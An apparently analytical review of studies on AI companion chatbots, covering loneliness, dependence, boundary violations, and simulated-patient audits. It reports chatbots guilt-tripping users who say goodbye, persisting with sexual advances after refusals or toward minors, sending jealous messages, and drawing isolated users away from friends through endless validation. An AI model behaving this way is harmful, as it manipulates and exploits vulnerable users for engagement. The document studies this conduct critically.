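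Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly in all groups over the month. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain this, since the study had no comparison group without a chatbot.

"Heavy" use was also fairly light. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the required five, and the heaviest user averaged 28. The typical user in the larger Ash study had the app open for 84 minutes a day.

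In Zhao and colleagues' trial, daily AI use made practically no difference to how much abstaining reduced loneliness. If time spent caused the harm, the heaviest daily users should have benefited most. But participants reported their own hours and mostly used AI for practical purposes, so the result might not apply to someone who confides in a chatbot for three hours a night.

### Following people for a year

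Trials rarely last longer than a month, and dependence may take longer to develop. Repeated surveys of the same people can cover a year and at least show whether heavier chatbot use comes before or after dependence or isolation.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Increased social chatbot use predicted increased emotional isolation, which they measured with a single question. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, the increase in isolation appeared four months later, and isolation in turn predicted more chatbot use. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict feeling less connected. Folk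 and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

An older study of adolescents is consistent with the result from that broader measure. In *AI Technology Panic* (2024), Huang, Lai and colleagues surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but not the reverse. This is evidence against the view that dependence makes teenagers depressed, but two surveys can easily miss an effect that builds up and fades between them. The study also predates today's chatbots and covers AI in general, not only AI companions.

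Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. A quarter of them had stopped using it. Among the 331 still using chatbots, the number who described some form of companionship rose from 173 to 217. This fits the idea that use becomes more personal over time, although people who grew close to their chatbot were probably also more likely to keep using it.

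People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person (β = −0.17), and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Based on Zhang and colleagues' coefficients, reduced human contact explains a bit more than a quarter of the link between chatbot use and lower well-being, though the estimates are imprecise. The path through contact is about −0.17 × 0.14 = −0.02, while −0.06 remains after accounting for contact. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that reduced contact mainly explains the link.

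The direction is also uncertain, because chatbot use, human contact and well-being in this analysis all come from the second survey. Someone who moves to a new city may see fewer people, feel worse and talk to Character.AI more, all because of the move. How intensively people used chatbots at the start had no significant direct link with their well-being a year later (β = −0.03).

Nearly two-thirds of the original sample is also missing from the follow-up survey. The study understates the harm if the people who had become most withdrawn ignored the second invitation, and overstates it if contented users had lost interest in surveys about chatbots.

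One-off surveys are weaker evidence still, but they suggest which differences to look for. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, especially if they had few human connections. Among these users, the more emotionally dependent were lonelier. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. A single survey question about "using AI companions" would mix up companionship, support-seeking and dependence.

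### Relief after a conversation

Experiments on single conversations give the most favourable results. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that companions reduced loneliness about as much as interacting with another person did. According to a 2026 review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, the other person was a stranger, and companions did better than watching YouTube, journaling or talking to a task-based assistant.

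Over a longer period the advantage seems to disappear. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment by Li, Folk and colleagues in which university students interacted with a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen student, or kept a journal. Loneliness fell most among those paired with a student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. The comparison may have favoured the human partners because, according to the review, those pairs first met briefly face to face.

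A pleasant conversation may also change whom people turn to next time. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI wanted an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person.

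Shi and colleagues interpret this as a drift away from human connection. But judging by the group sizes implied by their statistical tests, about 68% of the AI group already preferred an AI, so talking to one for five minutes barely changed their preference. Among people who talked to a stranger, the share preferring an AI fell from about 62% to 46%. Their shift toward strangers, whom they found much less judgmental than they had expected, accounts for most of the gap between the groups.

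Longer exposure looks more worrying. When the same researchers analysed the 981 participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial, they found that a month of daily conversations shifted preferences towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations turned personal. This shift in stated preferences doesn't show that participants spent less time with other people, though it could lead them to.

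### When a chatbot changes or disappears

When a company changes or withdraws a chatbot, it in effect runs a crude version of the deactivation trial on all its users at once. In February 2023 Replika's maker removed erotic role-play, and users who had treated the chatbot as a partner found that its replies now rejected their advances. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it for paying users after an outcry, and later retired it. Many users of both described their feelings as grief, as did users of Soulmate, a companion chatbot that shut down altogether.

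Events like these have an advantage as evidence because the company chooses the date. A user's bad week can easily cause an evening of heavy use, but it can't have caused the company's change. However, the evidence comes mostly from people who chose to post or give interviews about their loss, and few researchers had measured anyone's mood beforehand.

Grief is good evidence of attachment but weaker evidence of dependence. A client may cry when her therapist retires and be fine within a month. If she couldn't sleep or work until she found a replacement, that would look more like withdrawal. *Large Language Lovers (2026)*, a study of people in close relationships with chatbots, describes what users do to recover their companions. Its questions about significant events in the relationship cover both arguments and model updates. Trying to restore a lost companion could reflect dependence or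 an ordinary wish to get back something one liked.

Kirk and colleagues created a small loss under controlled conditions. At the end of a month of conversations, they offered participants extra time to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% accepted. The odds of accepting were 2.02 times as high as after a single conversation. The researchers describe this as "twice as likely", but odds are not probabilities, and the ratio implies that roughly 28% said goodbye after one conversation, so many of the goodbyes were probably politeness. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

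Zhao and colleagues' participants lost access to AI for two weeks without becoming more distressed on average. However, the researchers accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who couldn't face giving it up, who are the most likely to suffer when a service closes.

A better study would survey users shortly before an announced change and again afterwards, and do the same with users of a similar chatbot that stays as it is:

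effect = (after − before, changed chatbot) − (after − before, unchanged chatbot)

If loneliness rose by 0.4 points among users of the retired model and by 0.1 among the others, the retirement would account for about 0.3 points of the rise. Repeating the survey three months later would help researchers tell whether the loss was temporary or lasting. Companies usually announce retirements in advance, so researchers have time to plan these surveys.

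### How comfort and loneliness can go together

Kirk and colleagues' trial is the best guide to why the evidence seems to conflict, because it measured both short-term and longer-term effects in the same people. Immediately after a conversation, the warm versions lifted mood by about 2.5 points more than the cold ones. The lift shrank over the month, and by the end emotional health was the same in both groups. An experiment that stopped after one conversation would have correctly found a short-term benefit but missed its decline.

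Results also depend on what the chatbot replaces. Suppose an hour with a companion chatbot lowers someone's loneliness by 10 points for the evening, while an hour with a friend lowers it by 15 and leads to an invitation for Saturday. The chatbot helps a user who would otherwise have been alone, but a user who would have seen the friend ends up 5 points lonelier and misses the invitation. Elizabeth Dunn, who worked on both the year-long survey and the student experiment, compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you're starving and have nothing else.

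Some of the long-term association must also come from lonely people choosing to use chatbots. The year-long survey shows this directly, and in the Kai trial the loneliest students wrote about twice as much as the least lonely. Nobody yet knows how much of the association remains after accounting for this. The randomised results suggest that any average effect over a few weeks is small, around a tenth of a standard deviation or less for loneliness.

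As with the grandiosity scores in the larger Ash study, a small average change could hide serious harm to a few people. If a warm chatbot made one user in 20 worse by a full standard deviation and left the other 19 unchanged, average emotional health would fall by 0.05 standard deviations, which is just within Kirk and colleagues' interval. To find those users, researchers would have to repeat the deactivation trial with people who talk to a companion every day and have already tried to stop. Some might refuse to give it up for $40 a week, and the number who refused would be worth recording.

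## Boundary violations and manipulation in real conversations

Researchers have to examine conversations to find out whether chatbots make sexual advances, claim to be in love or press people to stay, because loneliness scores only show how a user is doing. They also need a standard for judging the chatbot's behavior, and psychotherapy is the obvious source.

### What therapists may not do

A therapist commits a boundary violation by breaking the limits of the helping role in a way that exploits or harms the client. The clearest case is having sex with a client. Other cases include declaring love to a client, borrowing money from her, or talking her out of ending a treatment she no longer needs. Smaller departures from routine aren't necessarily violations. Hugging a client on the day of her father's funeral is unusual, but many colleagues would defend the therapist if she welcomed the hug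 and he gave it for her sake.

These rules exist because the therapist has more power than the client. The client tells him things she has told nobody else, learns little about him in return, and may believe she can't cope without him. If he asks her out, her "yes" is poor evidence of what she wants, so professional codes forbid sex with current clients even when the client consents. He has also taken on a duty to act in her interest, and his own needs for money, company or admiration can lead him to neglect it without noticing.

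*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar danger in medicine. A doctor controls which drugs a patient can get and shapes how the patient understands their own health. That power is a risk even when the doctor is good, but it does harm only if the doctor stops acting in the patient's interest.

### Restating the rules for a program

The inequality partly carries over to chatbots. Users confide in a companion that has no secrets to share in return, and the company can change its character, raise its price or switch it off. But users can close the app at any time, and some services let them rewrite the chatbot's messages, which a client can't do with a therapist's words. Closing the app is harder for someone who confides only in the chatbot than for someone with plenty of friends.

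Whether a company has a duty depends on what it has offered. A company that sells a therapy chatbot invites users to trust it as they would a clinic, so it's fair to hold the product to a clinic's rules, while a company that sells a virtual girlfriend has promised something else. General-purpose chatbots are harder to judge because users can give them a role that the company never advertised. Sharma and colleagues found that in conversations where users were strongly attached to Anthropic's chatbot Claude, its most common role was substitute therapist.

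Therapists have needs of their own, but there is no good evidence that a chatbot that writes "I need you" needs anything. The company that runs it, however, may earn more when people stay longer and subscribe. It therefore makes sense to judge the product's conduct without asking what the program wants. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for companion chatbots, defines manipulation by conduct, listing guilt, withdrawal of affection and pressure to subscribe.

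| Conduct of a therapist | Restated as conduct of a product |
|---|---|
| Makes a sexual advance | Sends sexual messages that the user didn't invite, or continues after a refusal |
| Confides in the client for comfort | Invents troubles that the user feels obliged to soothe |
| Keeps a client in treatment for the fee | Discourages the user from leaving, or charges for affection |
| Resents the client's other relationships | Writes jealous messages about friends or partners |

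### How transcripts become counts

Researchers can analyse conversations by hand in small studies. For *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) collected 75 chat transcripts, along with diaries and interviews, from 24 people who often used AI for emotional support. One researcher labelled the transcripts, and the team then discussed the themes. They counted how many of the 24 people each theme applied to, so people who shared more conversations did not have more influence on the counts.

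To label tens of thousands of conversations, researchers need a procedure that other people, or a language model, can repeat. They draw a random sample and write a codebook, which is a list of categories with definitions and examples. Two people separately apply the codebook to the same conversations, and the researchers calculate Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance. If kappa is low, the researchers rewrite the definitions and test them on a new batch. Once the two people agree well enough, the researchers give a language model the codebook and compare its labels with the human ones before using it to label the rest.

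Careful coding cannot correct a skewed sample. If people share only their strangest conversations, even perfect coding won't show how common such conversations are overall.

### Conversations that Replika users posted

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, analysed 35,390 conversation excerpts from screenshots that 10,149 people had posted on a Reddit forum for Replika users between March 2017 and March 2023. Their first codebook listed outcomes such as financial loss but missed harms such as manipulation and infidelity, so they rewrote it around 13 kinds of harmful conduct. Kappa between the two human coders was above 0.67 in every category. After reaching a kappa of 0.66 against the human labels, GPT-4o labelled most of the excerpts.

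The paper classed 29.3% of the excerpts as harmful. The table lists the kinds of harm closest to a boundary violation. It gives each one first as a share of the harmful excerpts, which is the figure the paper reports, and then as a share of all the excerpts.

| Conduct | Share of harmful excerpts | Share of all excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual misconduct | 16.3% | 4.7% |
| Disregard for the user's feelings | 13.2% | 3.8% |
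| Verbal abuse | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Control | 6.2% | 1.8% |
| Manipulation | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Infidelity | 3.0% | 0.9% |

In an example of control, a user asked whether to leave work early, and Replika said yes, because the user wanted to spend more time with it. In an example of manipulation, it asked for a necklace that cost more of the app's coins than the user had.

The 29.3% figure is probably too high even for the forum. Human coders found harmful conduct in 454 of the 2,000 excerpts they read, or 22.7%. GPT-4o apparently flagged about 29.7% of the remaining excerpts, a rate nearly a third higher. The difference is too large to be due to chance.

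Some users also provoked the conduct. In one popular challenge, they gave Replika a virtual gun or knife to see what it would do. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish harmful conduct started by the chatbot from harmful conduct started by the user. They call the chatbot a "perpetrator" if it makes an unprompted sexual advance, and an "enabler" if it fails to object to a user's dangerous plan. This distinction shouldn't excuse much in a therapy chatbot, because a human therapist has to keep the boundary even when the client is the first to cross it.

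### Complaints in app reviews

Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, searched 154,315 English-language Google Play Store reviews of Replika for complaints about unwanted sexual behaviour. They dropped very short and longer reviews, kept the 35,105 that a program rated as negative, and had GPT-3.5 pick out 1,040 that seemed relevant. Two people read all of these and rejected 240 as false alarms, leaving 800.

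Each filter could also have removed real complaints. A review that took a hundred words to describe what happened was over the length limit, and one that praised the app before mentioning the advances may have counted as positive. Apart from a test batch of 500, nobody checked the reviews that GPT-3.5 had not flagged, so the true number of complaints is probably higher than 800.

In 177 of the 800 reviews, the chatbot persisted with inappropriate behaviour, often after the user had objected. In 106 it sent or asked for unwanted photos, and in 93 it used advances to sell a subscription. Another 85 reviewers described safety measures that didn't work. One had chosen the "brother" setting to avoid flirting, but Replika flirted anyway. Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors.

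Complaints rose and fell with the company's decisions. They surged around September 2022, when Replika's avatars began sending selfies, and peaked at 2.97% of the month's reviews in December, when the company added erotic selfies from male avatars. (The paper's text puts the peak in December 2023, but its data end in October 2023 and its timeline indicates 2022.) The peak came just before the press began covering the story, so publicity is unlikely to have caused it. Complaints dropped after the company restricted sexual features in early 2023. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company restored erotic role-play for some users a month later.

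Both Replika studies cover older models, but recent interviews describe similar behavior. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one woman's AI companion insulted her and told her not to wear a dress to a party. While another woman was visiting her boyfriend, her companion sent notifications asking why she was with someone else.

### Saying goodbye

Pressure on users to stay is easier to test than most boundary violations because researchers can repeat a goodbye as many times as they need. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) reports 200 such tests on each of six apps. In each test, GPT-4o wrote the user's side of a short conversation, which ended with a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people then judged whether the app's reply was manipulative, and they almost always agreed.

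PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59% of the farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app, never did. The headline average of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the figure to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the chatbots claimed to be hurt, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss or, in role-play, grabbed the user by the arm.

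The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", but none came from a user who was actually leaving. Its survey of actual behaviour found that just under a quarter of users on three apps said goodbye before they left, so the chatbot has no chance to use these tactics on most users.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults talk to a companion chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six randomly chosen replies, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

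| Jessie's reply | Average further time | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Hurt at being left | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| "One more thing" to say first | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

The abstract's claim of up to 14 times more engagement evidently refers to the number of messages. Time spent rose at most about sixfold, or by 82 seconds.

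People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. In a second experiment, enjoyment was about 57 out of 100 whether Jessie said a plain goodbye or had "one more thing" to say, but curiosity was higher after "one more thing", at about 68 compared with 51. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages in the first experiment, as when people told Jessie off. Among 250 participants who wrote back after a manipulative reply, about 75% repeated that they wanted to go, and 43% were polite about it.

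Some of this effect is ordinary politeness, since a plain goodbye doesn't call for a reply, but almost anyone told that a friend has one more thing to say will ask what it is. A better control would have been a harmless question, such as whether the user would like a reminder tomorrow. The experiments show that a single message can keep people talking after they have said they are leaving, but they don't show that anyone stayed for an hour or came back more often.

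The most effective tactic, "one more thing", was also one of the least resented. In a further experiment, people each read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating was 74 out of 100 for the grabbed arm, 46 for a neutral reply and 43 for "one more thing". A company that watched only complaints and cancellations might therefore drop the crude tactics and keep the most effective one.

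### What companies found in their own logs

Companies can sample all their conversations, including ordinary ones that users don't post online. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company is concerned about exclusive attachment at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

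These percentages come from an automatic classifier, and rare events are hard to classify. Suppose a share p of users really are this attached, and the classifier flags a share s of them and, wrongly, a share f of everyone else:

share flagged = p × s + (1 − p) × f

If OpenAI's system detects 80% of true cases and wrongly flags only 0.1% of other users, a flagged share of 0.15% implies a true share of about 0.06%, and two out of three flagged users are false alarms. With the same detection rate and no false alarms, the true share is 0.19%. OpenAI explains that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases, but it doesn't report either rate. Diel and colleagues also point out that nobody has independently verified OpenAI's figures.

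OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time when judging ChatGPT's replies, but they did not judge whether users were too attached. OpenAI also estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of its guidelines on emotional reliance by about 80%.

In Anthropic's study, Sharma and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", in which a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act in ways that don't fit their values. This is broader than a boundary violation, because a chatbot that scripts every message a woman sends her boyfriend may disempower her without making an advance or asking her to keep chatting.

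The most common severe form of disempowerment potential was the potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software. The researchers also examined 4,150 conversations with moderate or severe attachment and 3,850 with moderate or severe reliance, each equivalent to roughly 0.3% of the sample.

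To check the classifier, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, giving 350 labels. Claude Opus 4.5 matched 74% of the labels exactly and was within one level on 96%. The 96% figure overstates the agreement because each scale has only four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe". The researchers also added extra severe cases to the sample, so the test can't show how often the classifier raises false alarms in ordinary traffic.

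Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, so users' ratings would not have revealed the problem. That share fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. It stayed above average when users had come to believe something false.

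### Posts, conversations and users

The percentages in these studies differ enormously, largely because the researchers divided by different things.

| Study | What they counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Manipulative replies | Staged farewells on five apps | 37.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Excerpts with harmful conduct | Excerpts that users chose to post | 29.3% |
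| Namvarpour and colleagues | Complaints of sexual harassment | All reviews collected | 0.5% |
| OpenAI | Users with signs of heightened attachment | Users active in a week | 0.15% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential to distort beliefs | Conversations | 0.076% |
| OpenAI | Messages with signs of heightened attachment | Messages | 0.03% |

The two studies use posts and reviews, which come from people with something to show or complain about. They leave out users who deleted Replika in disgust and told nobody, as well as users who chatted happily for a year and never posted.

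Rates per conversation can make a problem look rarer than it is for users. If a share p of conversations go wrong and each user has n conversations a year, then

share of users affected in a year = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

as long as the bad conversations fall on users at random. With p at 0.076% and 200 conversations a year, that is about 14% of users. If they instead cluster, so that each affected user has 20 of them, it is less than 1%. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation on its own and couldn't follow users from one to the next, so their data can't show which is closer to the truth.

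Even strongly attached users may send mostly ordinary-looking messages. If OpenAI's flagged users send an average number of messages and account for all the flagged ones, about a fifth of their messages show signs of attachment. If they send five times the average, the share is one in 25. A reviewer who reads a few messages at random could easily see nothing unusual.

### Users who want intimacy

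Many people choose a companion chatbot because they want romance or sex, so a sexual message to them is not always a violation. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, classed 665 posts (about 20%) as describing risky or undesired behaviour by the chatbot. Many of these writers complained of unwanted advances, but some complained that their companion had lost interest in sex. Restricting sexual content can also cause harm, as it did for the users who grieved when Replika removed erotic role-play.

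This objection is a good reason not to apply a therapist's rules to every chatbot, but it doesn't excuse a chatbot that ignores a refusal. Zhang and colleagues counted advances as misconduct when the user had expressed discomfort, refused or asked the chatbot to stop, so the same message could be acceptable to one user and misconduct towards another. Users who want romance haven't consented to everything, either. Namvarpour and colleagues found complaints even from people who had selected the "romantic partner" setting, one of whom had paid for it and then described the role-play as assault. A therapy chatbot should meet the stricter standard, under which advances are wrong even if the user agrees to them, because the user came for treatment.

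Consent can't justify sexual messages to minors. Some reviewers reported that Replika continued sexual role-play after they said they were underage. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' posts, chatbots kept making advances after a refusal, and one user had to edit the messages to stop them. The researchers worry that teenagers use these conversations to learn what to expect from intimacy. If a chatbot treats a boy's refusals as part of the role-play, he may come to treat a girlfriend's refusals the same way.

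The commercial motive matters even when an adult does want intimacy. At the seventh message, a chatbot offered one reviewer blurred lingerie pictures, supposedly because it had missed him. He might have welcomed a romance he had started himself, but here the affection was a sales pitch. Sharma and colleagues accept that adults sometimes choose to give up authority, but see more danger when this happens without informed consent or safeguards. A user who doesn't know that the affection is there to sell subscriptions hasn't given informed consent.

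Coders can apply these distinctions only if they see enough of the conversation. For each sexual message, they need to know whether the user invited it, whether the user had already said no, and whether a request for payment followed. A screenshot often leaves out at least one of these details.

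## Outside raters, simulated patients and automatic scoring

Researchers can generate complete conversations by having a language model play a patient. They write a description of the patient's history, symptoms and way of talking, and the model talks to the chatbot in that role. The conversation runs for many messages, which gives slow changes time to appear. Clinicians or another language model then score the transcript. No real patient is at risk, and the same simulated patient can talk to any number of chatbots.

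Tests that use a single message can miss failures that appear in longer conversations. *TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) tested three mental health chatbots with 50 direct statements about suicide, and the chatbots offered suitable crisis resources 85% to 92% of the time. But all three failed in some conversations where a simulated patient only hinted at suicidal thoughts over several messages.

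### Six supportive replies

Relational harm can be harder to spot than a missed crisis because there may be no single bad reply. Suppose researchers model a simulated patient on Tom, the user who confides only in his chatbot, as he was when he still saw his friend Marcus every week. A judge rates each of the chatbot's replies from 1 (safe) to 10 (clearly harmful), first without seeing the earlier conversation and then with it.

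| What happens | Reply alone | Reply in context |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus cancels dinner again, and the chatbot agrees that this hurts | 1 | 1 |
| Tom wonders about ringing Marcus, and the chatbot tells him he can wait until he feels ready | 1 | 2 |
| Marcus texts to ask if Tom is all right, and the chatbot points out that nobody is owed an instant answer | 1 | 3 |
| Tom finds the chatbot easier to talk to than Marcus, and it is glad he has somewhere to feel heard | 2 | 5 |
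| Marcus suggests Saturday but Tom is tired, so the chatbot drafts a kind message declining | 1 | 7 |
| Marcus goes quiet, and the chatbot sympathises and offers to talk whenever Tom likes | 2 | 8 |

By the fifth reply, Tom has gone from wanting to ring his friend Marcus to turning down an invitation. The chatbot never advises him to avoid Marcus, but it hasn't asked whether he would miss him. When the judge scores each reply separately, the average is 1.3, but the conversation as a whole deserves a score closer to 8.

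The judge also needs information about what Marcus is like. If he had spent years borrowing money from Tom and mocking him, the same six replies would have been good support.

### Four studies with simulated patients

TherapyProbe and *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) look for conversations that go wrong. *EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) and *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) also measure whether the simulated patient gets better or worse.

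| Study | Chatbots tested | Simulated patients | Scoring | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues | Three small open-source mental health models | Six profiles, played by Llama 3 8B | A small language model looks for six kinds of failure | 67 different failing conversations |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Nine general-purpose models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 | 30 profiles, played by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude models rate concern from 1 to 10 | Seriously concerning replies in at least 64% of 810 conversations |
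| Qiu and colleagues | Popular characters on Character.AI | Vulnerable users, played by GPT-4o | Symptom questionnaires before and after | Mental state worsened in 34.4% of simulations |
| Steenstra and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Character.AI's "Psychologist" | 15 people with alcohol problems, played by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Alliance, recovery, counselling skill, crises and bad outcomes | The chatbot with the highest alliance brought no significant recovery |

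The newest general-purpose models in the table date from 2025. The three in TherapyProbe are far weaker than the models most people use. Chandra and colleagues repeated their tests on further models, such as Llama 2 and Phi-2, which date from 2023. *One-shot emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) covered more chatbots, but it used one-off vignettes, which can't show how a conversation develops.

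### Patients who push for a failure

Weilnhammer and colleagues looked for "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops", in which a chatbot's replies would help most people but reinforce a particular user's problem. Endless reassurance, for example, can keep someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder checking. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting permission for something risky or coming to rely on the chatbot emotionally.

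The simulated users had instructions to draw out a failure within ten exchanges. In at least 518 of the 810 conversations (64%), a reply scored 7 or more for concern and the conversation then continued. This happened in only two of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 90 conversations. Except for Grok, newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, so 64% may well be too high for current models.

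Replies became more concerning as the conversations went on, and did so early and sharply when users sought dependence. Some of this increase must be due to the simulated users' persistence. But simulated users without a mental health problem had the same six aims and got replies that were significantly less concerning, so persistence can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers also replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue from there. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale than they did without the change. This small improvement suggests that correcting one reply would not have helped Tom much.

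Relational failures also partly formed their own group. After accounting for how badly a chatbot behaved overall, scores for encouraging dependence, avoidance and reassurance-seeking tended to go together, separately from scores for harm to others and stigma. A chatbot could therefore improve on average while encouraging more dependence. Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that adding empathy to prevent more obvious harm might have this effect.

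TherapyProbe searches for failures more systematically. At each step, its simulated patient chooses among six strategies, such as asking for validation or testing boundaries, and a search program returns to choices that led to failures before. The most common failure, found in 19 of the 67 conversations, was the "validation spiral", in which the chatbot keeps affirming a user who feels hopeless without suggesting another way of seeing things. In nine conversations, the chatbot eroded boundaries, for example by encouraging dependence.

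The count of 67 depends on the search method, so it is not a failure rate. With the same computing budget, a random search found only 29 failing conversations. The 67 probably include some false alarms. In a check against human labels, 82% of the detector's flags for missed crises were correct, but only 68% of its flags for boundary erosion were. If the detector was as accurate in each category here as in that check, about 49 of the 67 would be real failures. The true number could be lower, because a search that rewards any flagged conversation will also find ones the detector flags wrongly.

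### Patients who get better or worse

*EmoAgent* gives its simulated users the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and two measures of delusions and psychosis, the PDI and PANSS, before and after a chat. Scores worsened in 34.4% of simulations, which doesn't mean that a third of real users would get worse. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the same simulated users would worsen after a chat about a neutral topic such as gardening. If their answers varied only at random, nearly half would score worse the second time.

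Steenstra and colleagues built a more elaborate simulated patient. After every message from the chatbot, the patient updates ten ratings of its inner state, such as hopelessness and craving, and then decides how to respond. After each session it fills in the 36-item Working Alliance Inventory. A language model then writes a diary of the patient's week and chooses any bad outcomes, such as a relapse or a falling-out with family. They planned four weekly sessions with 30 patients per condition, drawn with repeats from 15 profiles. So many patients quit or died by suicide in the simulation that only 369 of 720 sessions took place.

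One version of ChatGPT had almost no instructions. A second version and the Gemini model had instructions to practise motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out a client's own reasons for changing. The study also included a booklet about drinking and a chatbot designed to be cruel.

After the first session, Character.AI's alliance score was 56 points above the cruel chatbot's, compared with 31 to 38 points for the others. But only ChatGPT without therapy instructions and Gemini led to significant recovery over the four weeks. Character.AI also did worst of the four on adherence to motivational interviewing, which a language model scored using a manual written for human counsellors. One clinician who saw the results recognised the pattern from the start of her career, when clients liked her but didn't get better.

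The totals for bad outcomes are less convincing. Steenstra and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT without therapy instructions was the safest, and suggest that the role of therapist may weaken a model's safeguards. But a patient who quit had no further weeks in which anything could go wrong, and the paper describes no adjustment for this. All 30 patients left the cruel chatbot after one session. The paper gives the other conditions' dropout as logarithms of the ratio to that number, so for ChatGPT without instructions the count is

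30 × e^(−0.57) ≈ 17

| Condition | Patients who quit after one session | Bad outcomes in total |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no therapy instructions | 17 | 217 |
| Character.AI | 13 | 268 |
| Gemini, therapy instructions | 12 | 262 |
| ChatGPT, therapy instructions | 8 | 362 |
| Booklet | 2 | 489 |

The conditions with the fewest early departures had the most bad outcomes. In the week after the first session, before early departures could affect the results, the booklet had the fewest bad outcomes. The ranking therefore probably reflects how long patients stayed at least as much as how well the chatbots treated them.

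### How closely a model's ratings match clinicians'

Weilnhammer and colleagues had 27 doctors rate 375 exchanges for concern. The doctors' ratings correlated at 0.49 with the language model's and at only 0.41 with each other's. This looks poor for everyone, but the judge does better than 0.49 suggests, since much of the disagreement is noise in the individual doctors' ratings. Its correlation with the average of a very large panel of such doctors would be about

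0.49 / √0.41 ≈ 0.77

That figure somewhat overstates agreement, because the researchers picked similar numbers of exchanges from each of the judge's ten score levels. Ordinary conversations contain fewer extremes and more borderline cases, which are harder to agree on. None of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist, and the other 17 didn't give one. A psychiatrist who also rated 270 whole conversations agreed with the judge more closely (0.73), but he was the study's first author and had helped write the simulated patients.

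Raters can agree more when the question is narrower. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) cites a safety benchmark on which agreement was 0.77 among licensed clinicians and 0.81 between their consensus and a language-model judge.

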